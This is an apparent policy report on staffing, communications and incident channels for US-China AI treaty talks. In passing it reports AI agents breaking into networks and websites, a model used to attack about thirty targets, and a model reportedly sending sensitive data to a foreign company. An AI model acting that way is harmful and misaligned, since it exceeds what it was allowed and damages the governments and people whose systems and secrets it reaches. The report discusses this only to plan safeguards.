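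The White House has started to close the gap by moving experts closer to decision-makers. In October it was planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings. That would hurt a negotiation too, because a delegation given only welcome test results could agree to a limit that doesn't restrict anything dangerous.

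It is less clear who would be in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October Trump chose Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes mostly domestic work for it, including a report on AI risks due within 120 days. Bessent still leads the talks with China. Unless Trump gives one of the two men authority over the other, a chief negotiator would have to satisfy both. But one of Clayton's deputies runs the federal personnel office, which could help with hiring.

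CISA lost about 1,000 people in 2025, nearly a third of its workforce. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences* (2026) reports that the agency has since added more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the others during a restructuring, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026). A government that reorganised its AI agencies at the start of a negotiation could lose months of hiring in the same way.

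### Who holds what in Beijing

China's foreign ministry would probably manage the talks, but Asia Society thinks it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the bodies that would carry out an agreement. The Cyberspace Administration registers generative AI services and requires their developers to submit security assessments. The industry ministry sets technical standards, and the state planning commission decides where much of the investment goes. The army, the police and the intelligence service have their own interests in AI and are used to keeping them private.

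He Lifeng can speak for the trade and finance officials, but not for the army or the security services. Cai Qi may matter more, although he is not a negotiator. Cai sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration, so warnings about AI from that system can reach Xi through him. His presence in Shenzhen is weak evidence of his importance here, since a chief of staff would probably have attended anyway.

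CAISI has no exact Chinese counterpart. The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, institutes and laboratories that does no testing of its own, though several members, including the Shanghai AI Lab, do test models. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, so including its staff in the Chinese delegation would be awkward. According to Asia Society, American officials have made little effort to get to know researchers from these institutions at international meetings. The two governments could easily begin to fix that by each naming ten technical people and letting them meet before the formal talks.

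### The work behind one clause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. A delegation would need several kinds of specialist to negotiate this clause alone.

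A model evaluator would have to explain what the computing limit means in practice. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the limit allows, so the limit is below what companies have already used. It would also need lowering as training methods improved, as Samuel Hammond expected of any such threshold.

A data-centre specialist would turn the number into something inspectors can look for. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work half the time. It would reach the limit in two billion seconds, or about 23,000 days. A thousand such chips would reach it in 23 days, and 100,000 chips in less than six hours. Monthly inspections might catch the smaller installation, but the larger one would need constant monitoring. Verification engineers would then have to design equipment that can tell training from ordinary use without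 revealing a company's trade secrets.

The lawyers would ask what counts as one training run. A company could train a model with 6 × 10²³ operations, stop, and continue from the same point with 6 × 10²³ more, keeping each half within the legal limit while the total exceeds it.

Interpreters need to understand all this well enough to notice when the two texts differ in meaning. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a clause on "AI safety" could seem to cover accidents in one text and cyber-attacks in the other. In 1962 Arthur Dean talked informally about test-ban inspections without an interpreter, and the result shows how harmful such a misunderstanding can be.

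The lead negotiator would decide whether to accept a higher limit in return for better inspections, and would need a mandate from the head of government to make that trade. A legislative liaison would tell senators about the trade before they read about it in the press. The home team would check each proposal with the laboratories and the intelligence agencies. If the talks were in Geneva in winter, a question sent at six in the evening would arrive in Washington at noon and in Beijing at one in the morning. Either home team would then have about six normal office hours to work on the answer before the delegates returned at eight the next morning.

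### Clearances, pay and conflicts of interest

Much of this work would require security clearances, which take time. In September 2026, about 250 prospective CISA employees were waiting for theirs (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In June, the Homeland Security Secretary said that hiring about 600 people for the agency could take a year. Borrowing people who are already cleared would be quicker. The Energy Department's laboratories have some, since they test AI models in a Top Secret environment.

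Clearances would also create a problem in the negotiations. Under an executive order of June 2026, American agencies are developing a secret benchmark to decide which models have dangerous cyber capabilities. China has published a list of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers misuse for cyber-attacks and weapons as well as loss of control. American evaluators who know the benchmark's threshold could not tell it to the Chinese. The delegations would therefore need a second test that both could see, and the American home team would have to confirm that it identifies the same models as the secret benchmark.

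The usual complaint about government jobs is pay, which tops out at around $250,000 in the federal government, far below what AI companies offer, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. This may be less of a problem for a negotiation than for a permanent agency, because a researcher might accept a low salary for six months but not for ten years. The US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme, has recruited nearly 500 engineers from private companies, which suggests people will come if the government asks. But at a hearing reported by PYMNTS, members of Congress complained that the government had also lost nearly 500 technology employees.

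A fixed end date makes borrowing staff more attractive. IFP considers loans from other agencies and outside institutions too piecemeal to sustain CAISI, but a team that expects to disband does not need permanent staff. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* already offers guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal jobs. Loans still take people away from the lender's own work. If CAISI sent its best evaluators to Geneva for a year, it would have fewer people to test new models.

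Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. Asia Society notes that knowledge of how to build and test frontier models is concentrated in small teams at the leading companies. An engineer on leave from one of these companies would help write limits on their employer and its competitors, and might see the competitors' secrets. The usual remedy, keeping officials away from matters that affect a former employer, does not work here because a limit on training affects every leading company.

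The government could instead exclude anyone with company experience, and Burns's removal from CAISI suggests that some officials would like to. That would leave the delegation short of people who have managed a large training run. A more practical rule would let company staff advise but not negotiate, make them sell their shares, and bar them for some time afterwards from working on anything they learned about a competitor. Some of the best candidates would probably refuse those terms, as they might be giving up a fortune.

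### An illustrative estimate

Nobody seems to have published a staffing plan for talks like these, so the numbers below are only an illustration, based on assumptions that a government could easily change.

An intensive negotiation could have six working groups, perhaps on training limits, chips, inspections, military uses, incidents and the permanent body that would run the agreement. With five experts in each group, a delegation would need 30 experts. Four leaders, four lawyers, twelve interpreters (two per group, because interpreters tire quickly and take turns) and ten support staff, including the legislative liaison, would bring it to 60 people. If each expert had two people at home, one to check technical claims and another to get answers from other departments, the home team would add another 60, for a total of 120.

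At IFP's rate of $350,000 a person, the 120 staff would cost $42 million a year, about half the price of one F-35 fighter. The rate is too high for support staff and too low for senior researchers, and it leaves out travel and secure buildings. Even if the true cost were double, finding specialists would be harder than finding the money. The Manhattan Project employed about a thousand times as many people at its peak, but about 90 of these 120 would have to be specialists, and the government's main testing centre can afford perhaps 43 people.

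The total depends heavily on the number of subjects. The next table varies only the number of working groups and keeps the other 30 delegates fixed.

| Working groups | Delegation | Home team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| 3 | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 10 | 80 | 100 | 180 |

Each extra group adds fifteen people, so a narrow agreement saves staff as well as time. The first row still overstates the delegation's size, since one group doesn't need twelve interpreters. With two interpreters, the delegation would fall to 25 people.

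These numbers look high compared with past delegations. Averell Harriman took nine people to Moscow in 1963, and the 730 people at Bretton Woods came from 44 countries, an average of about 17 each. But Harriman was negotiating a treaty without inspections, and the nine don't include the officials who prepared his material in Washington. An AI agreement with detailed monitoring would need more people than Harriman took, though not necessarily six times as many. A government could start with two or three groups and add another only when the experts have no time for more work, not because another department wants to be represented.

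How a large team is organised matters as much as its size. Among 60 people there are 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible pairs. If everybody has to keep everybody else informed, they will have little time for other work. Suppose they are instead split into six teams of ten, each with five experts, two interpreters and three other staff. Each team has 45 pairs, so the six teams have 270. The six team heads also confer with one another, which adds 15 pairs and brings the total to 285, 84% fewer than without the teams.

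This structure slows communication between teams. If the chip experts discover that a new processor makes the training limit easier to evade, they must tell their head, who tells the head of the training group, who tells its experts. Someone may leave out an important detail. Oppenheimer's weekly colloquium at Los Alamos dealt with the same problem by bringing the divisions together, and a delegation could hold a similar meeting for everyone with the right clearance.

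### What the proposals plan for

The fullest proposals on AI describe the institutions that would run an agreement in more detail than the people who would negotiate it. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and then keep the chips in data centres that both countries audit. *Introducing Plan A* describes auditors and inspectors at the chip companies and factories. Each side would need to train its own, and the delegations would have to agree on what the auditors and inspectors may see.

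A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further and station Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American AI labs, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that if anyone in those labs discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn it and could use it in secret. Coe and Vaynman's dilemma about monitoring would apply to these inspectors too.

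*A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* lists the possibility that the initial treaty falls through, and accepts that slow progress on verification would make the plan riskier, more frantic and more expensive. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this understates the problem. Plan A aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power, but by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has either not started or is not on track. He adds that the parties would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. If he is right about the engineering, a government should hire verification engineers well before it chooses a delegation, because lawyers can draft a clause in a week, but the equipment needed to verify it is untested and would take longer to get working.

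Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, an Executive Council would oversee the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body beneath it would coordinate the restrictions and verification. The institute wants to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. This regime would need far more than 120 people, but the institute also sets out a staged version that builds up slowly from the present. A small team could therefore negotiate the first stage while others recruit for the next. The institute thinks governments should have measures ready before their leaders become interested, which is a good argument for paying a home team even when no talks are scheduled.

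Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, worked with OpenAI's model Astra to draft a proposal for a Strategic AI Dialogue led by Bessent and He Lifeng. The two leads would attend at least two of four meetings a year, preferably in Geneva. Each meeting would last two days. Technical experts would examine particular risks, senior officials would negotiate proposals and the two leads would approve decisions. Working groups would continue between meetings. Bishop has doubts about whether the politics will allow any of this.

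Bishop's proposed dialogue would have leaders with authority and regular access to experts, which the 2024 Geneva talks lacked. But it would be a permanent dialogue for reducing risks, with no deadline for an agreement. At four two-day meetings a year, the 52 days that the Board of Consultants took in 1946 would be spread over six and a half years. The working groups would have to do nearly all the drafting, so the speed of the dialogue would depend on whether their members had other jobs. Bishop lists 18 American bodies (counting the Treasury) and 15 Chinese ones that might take part. He wants only a small core to attend regularly, but the departments left out would probably object.

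### AI models as staff

Bishop's proposal is also a small piece of evidence on whether AI models can replace some of these people. One writer and a model produced a detailed design for an institution, which might otherwise have taken a small policy team some time. But the design has the weaknesses of a first draft. Its list of participants includes the Labor Department and two financial regulators but does not name CAISI, only its parent institute. Outsiders cannot tell whether Bishop or the model made that choice. And because only one side wrote the proposal, it does not show whether a model can help two sides agree.

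There is little good direct evidence on using AI models in treaty talks, so their usefulness has to be inferred from the tasks involved. Models are probably most useful where a mistake is easy to catch. They can compare a new draft with all the earlier ones, translate background papers, and search a clause for loopholes such as the divided training run. METR's time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which is good enough for suggesting loopholes for a lawyer to check, but not for interpreting a minister's final offer.

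If these tools let one person at home do the work of two, the home team in the estimate would fall from 60 to 30 and the total from 120 to 90. The delegation might shrink less, because much of its work is finding out what the other side will accept, and its members have to answer for what they promise.

Access to AI models would be a practical obstacle. IFP notes that CISA still could not use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, even though CISA exists to defend against the kind of cyber-attacks the model was good at. The two delegations also could not simply share a model. Asia Society describes an American order in 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. The Chinese delegation would also have reason not to enter its fallback position into an American company's product.

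The American delegation should hesitate too, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have a large financial interest in the treaty. Using their models to draft limits on them would bring back the conflict of interest that the delegation had tried to avoid in hiring. It could reduce the risk by running models from several companies on government computers, and by having a person with no ties to those companies check every clause that a model had helped to write.

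## The communications an intensive AI negotiation would need

A delegation in Geneva and a home team in Washington would spend much of their time writing to each other. The two leaders would need a way to settle disputes that their subordinates could not. Governments would also need to be able to reach each other at any hour if an AI system did something alarming. Negotiators would have to inform the people whose votes or cooperation the agreement depends on.

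| Who is talking | What they send | Speed needed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation and home team | Draft clauses, technical questions, instructions | Hours | The other side learns the fallback position |
| The two leaders | A few offers and assurances | Hours, or minutes in a crisis | A misunderstanding that their staffs don't know about |
| Governments during an incident | Warnings and replies | Minutes | A false alarm, or no answer |
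| Negotiators with legislators, allies, companies and the public | Briefings, then a published text | Days or weeks | A leak, or a treaty that nobody will approve or apply |

### The delegation and its capital

The delegates' link to their capital largely determines the pace of the talks, because they often can't continue until they have an answer. Suppose they refer thirty questions home, each of which depends on the previous answer. If an answer takes a day, they spend 30 days waiting. If it takes four hours, they spend 120 hours, or five days, provided that somebody replies around the clock. If the delegates and the officials at home work the same twelve-hour day, they can deal with three questions a day and need ten days.

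Faster answers reduce only the time spent waiting. If the delegates also need a day of talks with the other side before each question, the total falls from 60 days to 35. The delegates could also save time by dividing questions that don't depend on each other among working groups. Six groups that each sent five questions at the same pace would wait only five days, even if each answer took a day.

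Delegates with wider instructions need to ask their capital fewer questions. The capital could give them a range, instead of one figure, for the size of training run that companies must report, and tell them what to ask for in return for moving within it. If that let them settle twenty of the thirty questions themselves, they would wait ten days for answers to the rest at the slow rate and less than two at the fast one.

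Delegates risk agreeing to something their government won't accept. In July 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, took a walk in the woods near Geneva and worked out a compromise on medium-range missiles that went beyond their instructions. Both governments rejected it.

A home team can also work the delegation's hours, which in winter would mean starting at three in the morning in Washington or finishing at one in the morning in Beijing. The night staff could answer factual questions, but they might lack the authority to approve a concession, or might approve one without asking the laboratory staff who know why it is dangerous. Withdrawing an offer would probably take longer than waiting until morning in Washington.

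### The two leaders

Leaders sometimes use a *back channel*, a private line between trusted representatives outside the formal talks. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, used one in 1971 to break a deadlock over strategic weapons. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, didn't know about it. Kissinger left it unclear whether the deal covered submarine missiles, so the two governments had to bargain over that again. In an AI negotiation, the lead negotiator and at least one technical adviser would need to know what had passed through the back channel.

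Leaders also need a line for emergencies, as President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev found in the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October 1962 took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Before Kennedy replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a tougher message demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle.

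The idea of a hotline predated the crisis. PNND, a network of parliamentarians working on nuclear disarmament, dates the first drafts to 1954. In July 1962 the Soviet Union proposed better communications between heads of government, but, according to FAS's *Hotline*, only as part of a larger disarmament programme. In a paper after the crisis, the Americans suggested measures that the two countries could adopt separately from such a programme. The two countries signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, 190 days after the paper. The crisis gave both governments a strong motive to agree, but it probably also helped that they didn't have to settle a whole disarmament programme first.

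The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teletype link, which printed written messages, not a red telephone. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) describes a 10,000-mile cable running through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Writing gave each side time to translate and left a record. A radio circuit was the backup, and the two countries added satellite links under a 1971 agreement, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Today in History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers*, an anonymous account, says operators tested the line every hour.

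During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, not to join the war. An AI incident channel would similarly let one government explain an alarming event before the other reacts to it.

### Routine notices

Most messages between rival governments are routine. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following year. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Their duty officers exchange the notices that arms-control agreements require, such as at least 24 hours' warning of a long-range missile test launch. The notices follow fixed formats, so an officer can tell what kind of event a notice concerns without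 waiting for a full translation. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START alone.

In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the same centres for serious cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this link in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Moscow denied interfering, and the link gave the two governments no way to settle who was responsible. The same problem would arise if AI agents broke into a government network and the accused government denied sending them.

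Negotiators working on AI could copy both systems. Routine notices, such as those about a planned large training run, could go through a centre with fixed forms, and urgent warnings could go over a separate line. If everything went through the urgent line, its operators would soon stop treating messages as urgent.

### A line for when the networks fail

An AI incident might damage the networks that governments would use to discuss it. CATALINK, a proposal for a resilient crisis line, came out of two workshops at Stanford University in 2019 and is now a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *Last Chance* (2020), from the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security, describes the design, which would supplement existing hotlines.

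Each leader would have a small, simple computer, called a Puck, that does little except encrypt and send short texts. Anyone could inspect its software and hardware designs, and each country could have the processor made at a factory it trusts. Operators would exchange encryption keys in person before any crisis. A separate network would carry the messages by whatever route still worked, including satellites, fibre-optic cables, radio and relays on ships. The sender would get a receipt only after the recipient's Puck had decrypted the message.

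Starting the device, writing a message, delivering it and reading it in translation would take about ten minutes if someone was ready at the other end, so a message and its reply would take at least twenty. Standard messages that both sides had translated beforehand could make this much faster. The network would carry encrypted traffic all the time, so an eavesdropper couldn't tell from a sudden burst that a crisis had begun. Governments would hold regular rehearsals, because leaders might ignore or forget a device they had never used.

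The ten minutes are an estimate, because in 2020 CATALINK was still a design without a prototype. An AI channel wouldn't need every feature meant to survive a nuclear war. But CATALINK's simplicity would be useful, because two governments that suspected an AI system of tampering with their networks would have reason to doubt any message sent over those networks.

### What an AI incident channel has to settle

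Little has been published about the design of the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026. When Scott Bessent first proposed it, he argued for more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reports that Bessent's talks with He Lifeng covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyber or biological threats from non-state groups.

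Bessent added in November that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* ("The United States and China are creating a direct line on artificial intelligence"), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, quotes the official text of his speech. Neither government has published a definition of an incident, a deadline for replies or the names of the offices at each end of the line.

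An agreement to report AI incidents would need to define "incident". *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, quotes an investor who asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. Bessent's wording would leave gaps because it covers only a country's own models. He told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. Under his wording, China would have to report this to the United States, even though China was the victim and might not know about the leak. If the Americans noticed first, they would have no duty to warn China. A better rule would also require a government to report a serious incident that it discovers in the other country's models.

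The two governments could begin with a list of example incidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which proposes a dedicated line, suggests a malfunctioning autonomous system, the theft and spread of a frontier model's weights by criminals or other private groups, and a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing considers misuse by such groups the most promising subject for early cooperation, and AI-enabled cyber-attacks a logical place to start. Agreeing on danger thresholds should also be fairly safe for the United States. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) lists these "red lines" among the non-technical subjects less likely to help Chinese AI development.

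Washington and Beijing already have a leaders' hotline and a Defense Telephone Link, but according to the proposal for a dedicated line, these lack speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. A line is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would need duty officers at both ends who must acknowledge messages whatever the state of relations, and who can reach technical experts at any hour.

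China would have to choose one of its several AI regulators to handle these communications. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"), point out that the US government might not know of an incident in time to tell China. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and the White House's voluntary accord with the companies sets no reporting deadlines, so officials might learn of an incident from the news.

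Suppose a company takes three days to notice that its agents have broken into a foreign network and another day to tell the government. If the government then needs six hours to reach Beijing, the warning arrives 102 hours after the break-in. Requiring companies to report within an hour of noticing would save more than 20% of that time, while cutting the government's six hours to ten minutes would save less than 6%.

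Negotiators would need a way to authenticate messages. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted several foreign ministers. A forged warning could cause a panic, and officials could mistake a real one for a forgery. Exchanging keys in person, as CATALINK's designers propose, would help, as would requiring recipients to confirm any alarming message through a different channel.

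Two deadlines for a reply would be sensible. The duty officer could confirm receipt within fifteen minutes, and the government could say within six hours what it knows and what it has done. The cause might still be unknown by then, but the other side would learn whether the company had shut the system down. These times are illustrations, and governments would need to rehearse to find out whether they could meet them.

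If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which AFP quotes, and no deadline solves it. A government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident. Records of what the agents did, or proof that the company had stopped them, would help, but the victim might not believe those either. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a joint review after each incident, alongside shared definitions, routine exchanges and notification procedures. Reviews can't calm a crisis in its first hour, but a record of honesty over several smaller incidents would make the next assurance more believable.

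### Secrecy and disclosure

Negotiators need privacy to make offers that would be unpopular at home. The missile crisis ended partly because Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, privately told Dobrynin that the American missiles in Turkey would be removed. The Americans insisted on secrecy, which probably made the settlement possible. The secrecy also led the public, and many later officials, to believe that Khrushchev had backed down without getting anything similar in return.

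An American negotiator might want to offer looser chip controls in return for inspections. If the offer became public before China replied, senators could attack it without knowing what the United States would receive. Public attention also encourages negotiators to make speeches. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that some past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances".

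*Track 2* talks, which involve only private experts, let people test ideas without committing a government. The Brookings Institution and the Tsinghua centre have held such talks on AI since 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits them with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. But no follow-up meeting took place for two years, so the private talks didn't make up for governments' lack of interest.

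Secrecy becomes a problem when an agreement needs approval, as an American treaty does from the Senate. In 1985 the Senate formed a group of observers from both parties, who travelled to the arms talks in Geneva and received confidential briefings. In 1988 the Senate approved the treaty banning medium-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. President Reagan's support probably mattered more than the briefings, but senators who had followed the talks had fewer surprises. The government could avoid a Senate vote by calling the text an executive agreement, but American law would still require it to send the text to Congress, in confidence if necessary.

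Companies need to see a rule before they can follow it, and their engineers may know that a definition won't work. A government could show each leading company the same technical clauses on the same day, so that no competitor gained an advantage, while keeping its bargaining position private. Allies would need similar briefings, because Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential to making advanced chips and an agreement on chip supply would depend on people outside the negotiation.

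The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is unwritten, and an officer can't apply a limit that neither government has put on paper. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA, wants clear limits on which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

A reasonable compromise is to keep offers private, hold briefings during the talks for the people whose consent is needed, and publish the text before legislators vote on it. Some details, such as the weak points of monitoring equipment, would stay secret afterwards, because a government can publish too much, as the United States did with the Smyth Report in 1945.

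### Protecting the delegation's messages

A rival that reads a delegation's instructions can hold out for the most the delegation is allowed to concede. At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, Japan asked for a limit of 70% of the American tonnage in battleships and similar large warships. American codebreakers read telegrams from Tokyo showing that Japan would settle for 60%, so the Americans held out for 60% and got it. The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. At 70%, Japan would have had another 52,500 tons, equivalent to one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed.

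A limited search found no public case from 2026 in which someone used AI to break into a delegation's communications, though a successful intruder would try to stay hidden. There is evidence of similar attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that what it believed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty targets, including government agencies. By the company's own account, the model carried out most of the operation and the group got into a small number of the targets. According to the AFP report, OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

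These cases suggest that AI reduces the effort intrusion takes, so attackers could try every adviser, interpreter and assistant instead of only the chief negotiator, and one careless member could expose the whole delegation. If Bessent described Kimi's leak correctly, the delegation's own tools are also a danger, since a model that helps with drafting could send a fallback position to a company outside the talks.

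A delegation could reduce these risks with separate devices for its most sensitive messages, a secure room, and a rule against putting fallback positions into ordinary email or a commercial AI model. It could also send a steady flow of dummy traffic, as CATALINK's network would, so that a burst of messages doesn't reveal that it has asked for permission to make an offer. These precautions take time. If they add two hours to each of the thirty referrals in the four-hour example, the total wait grows from 120 hours to 180. It would make sense to keep the slowest procedures for questions that reveal what the delegation is prepared to concede.
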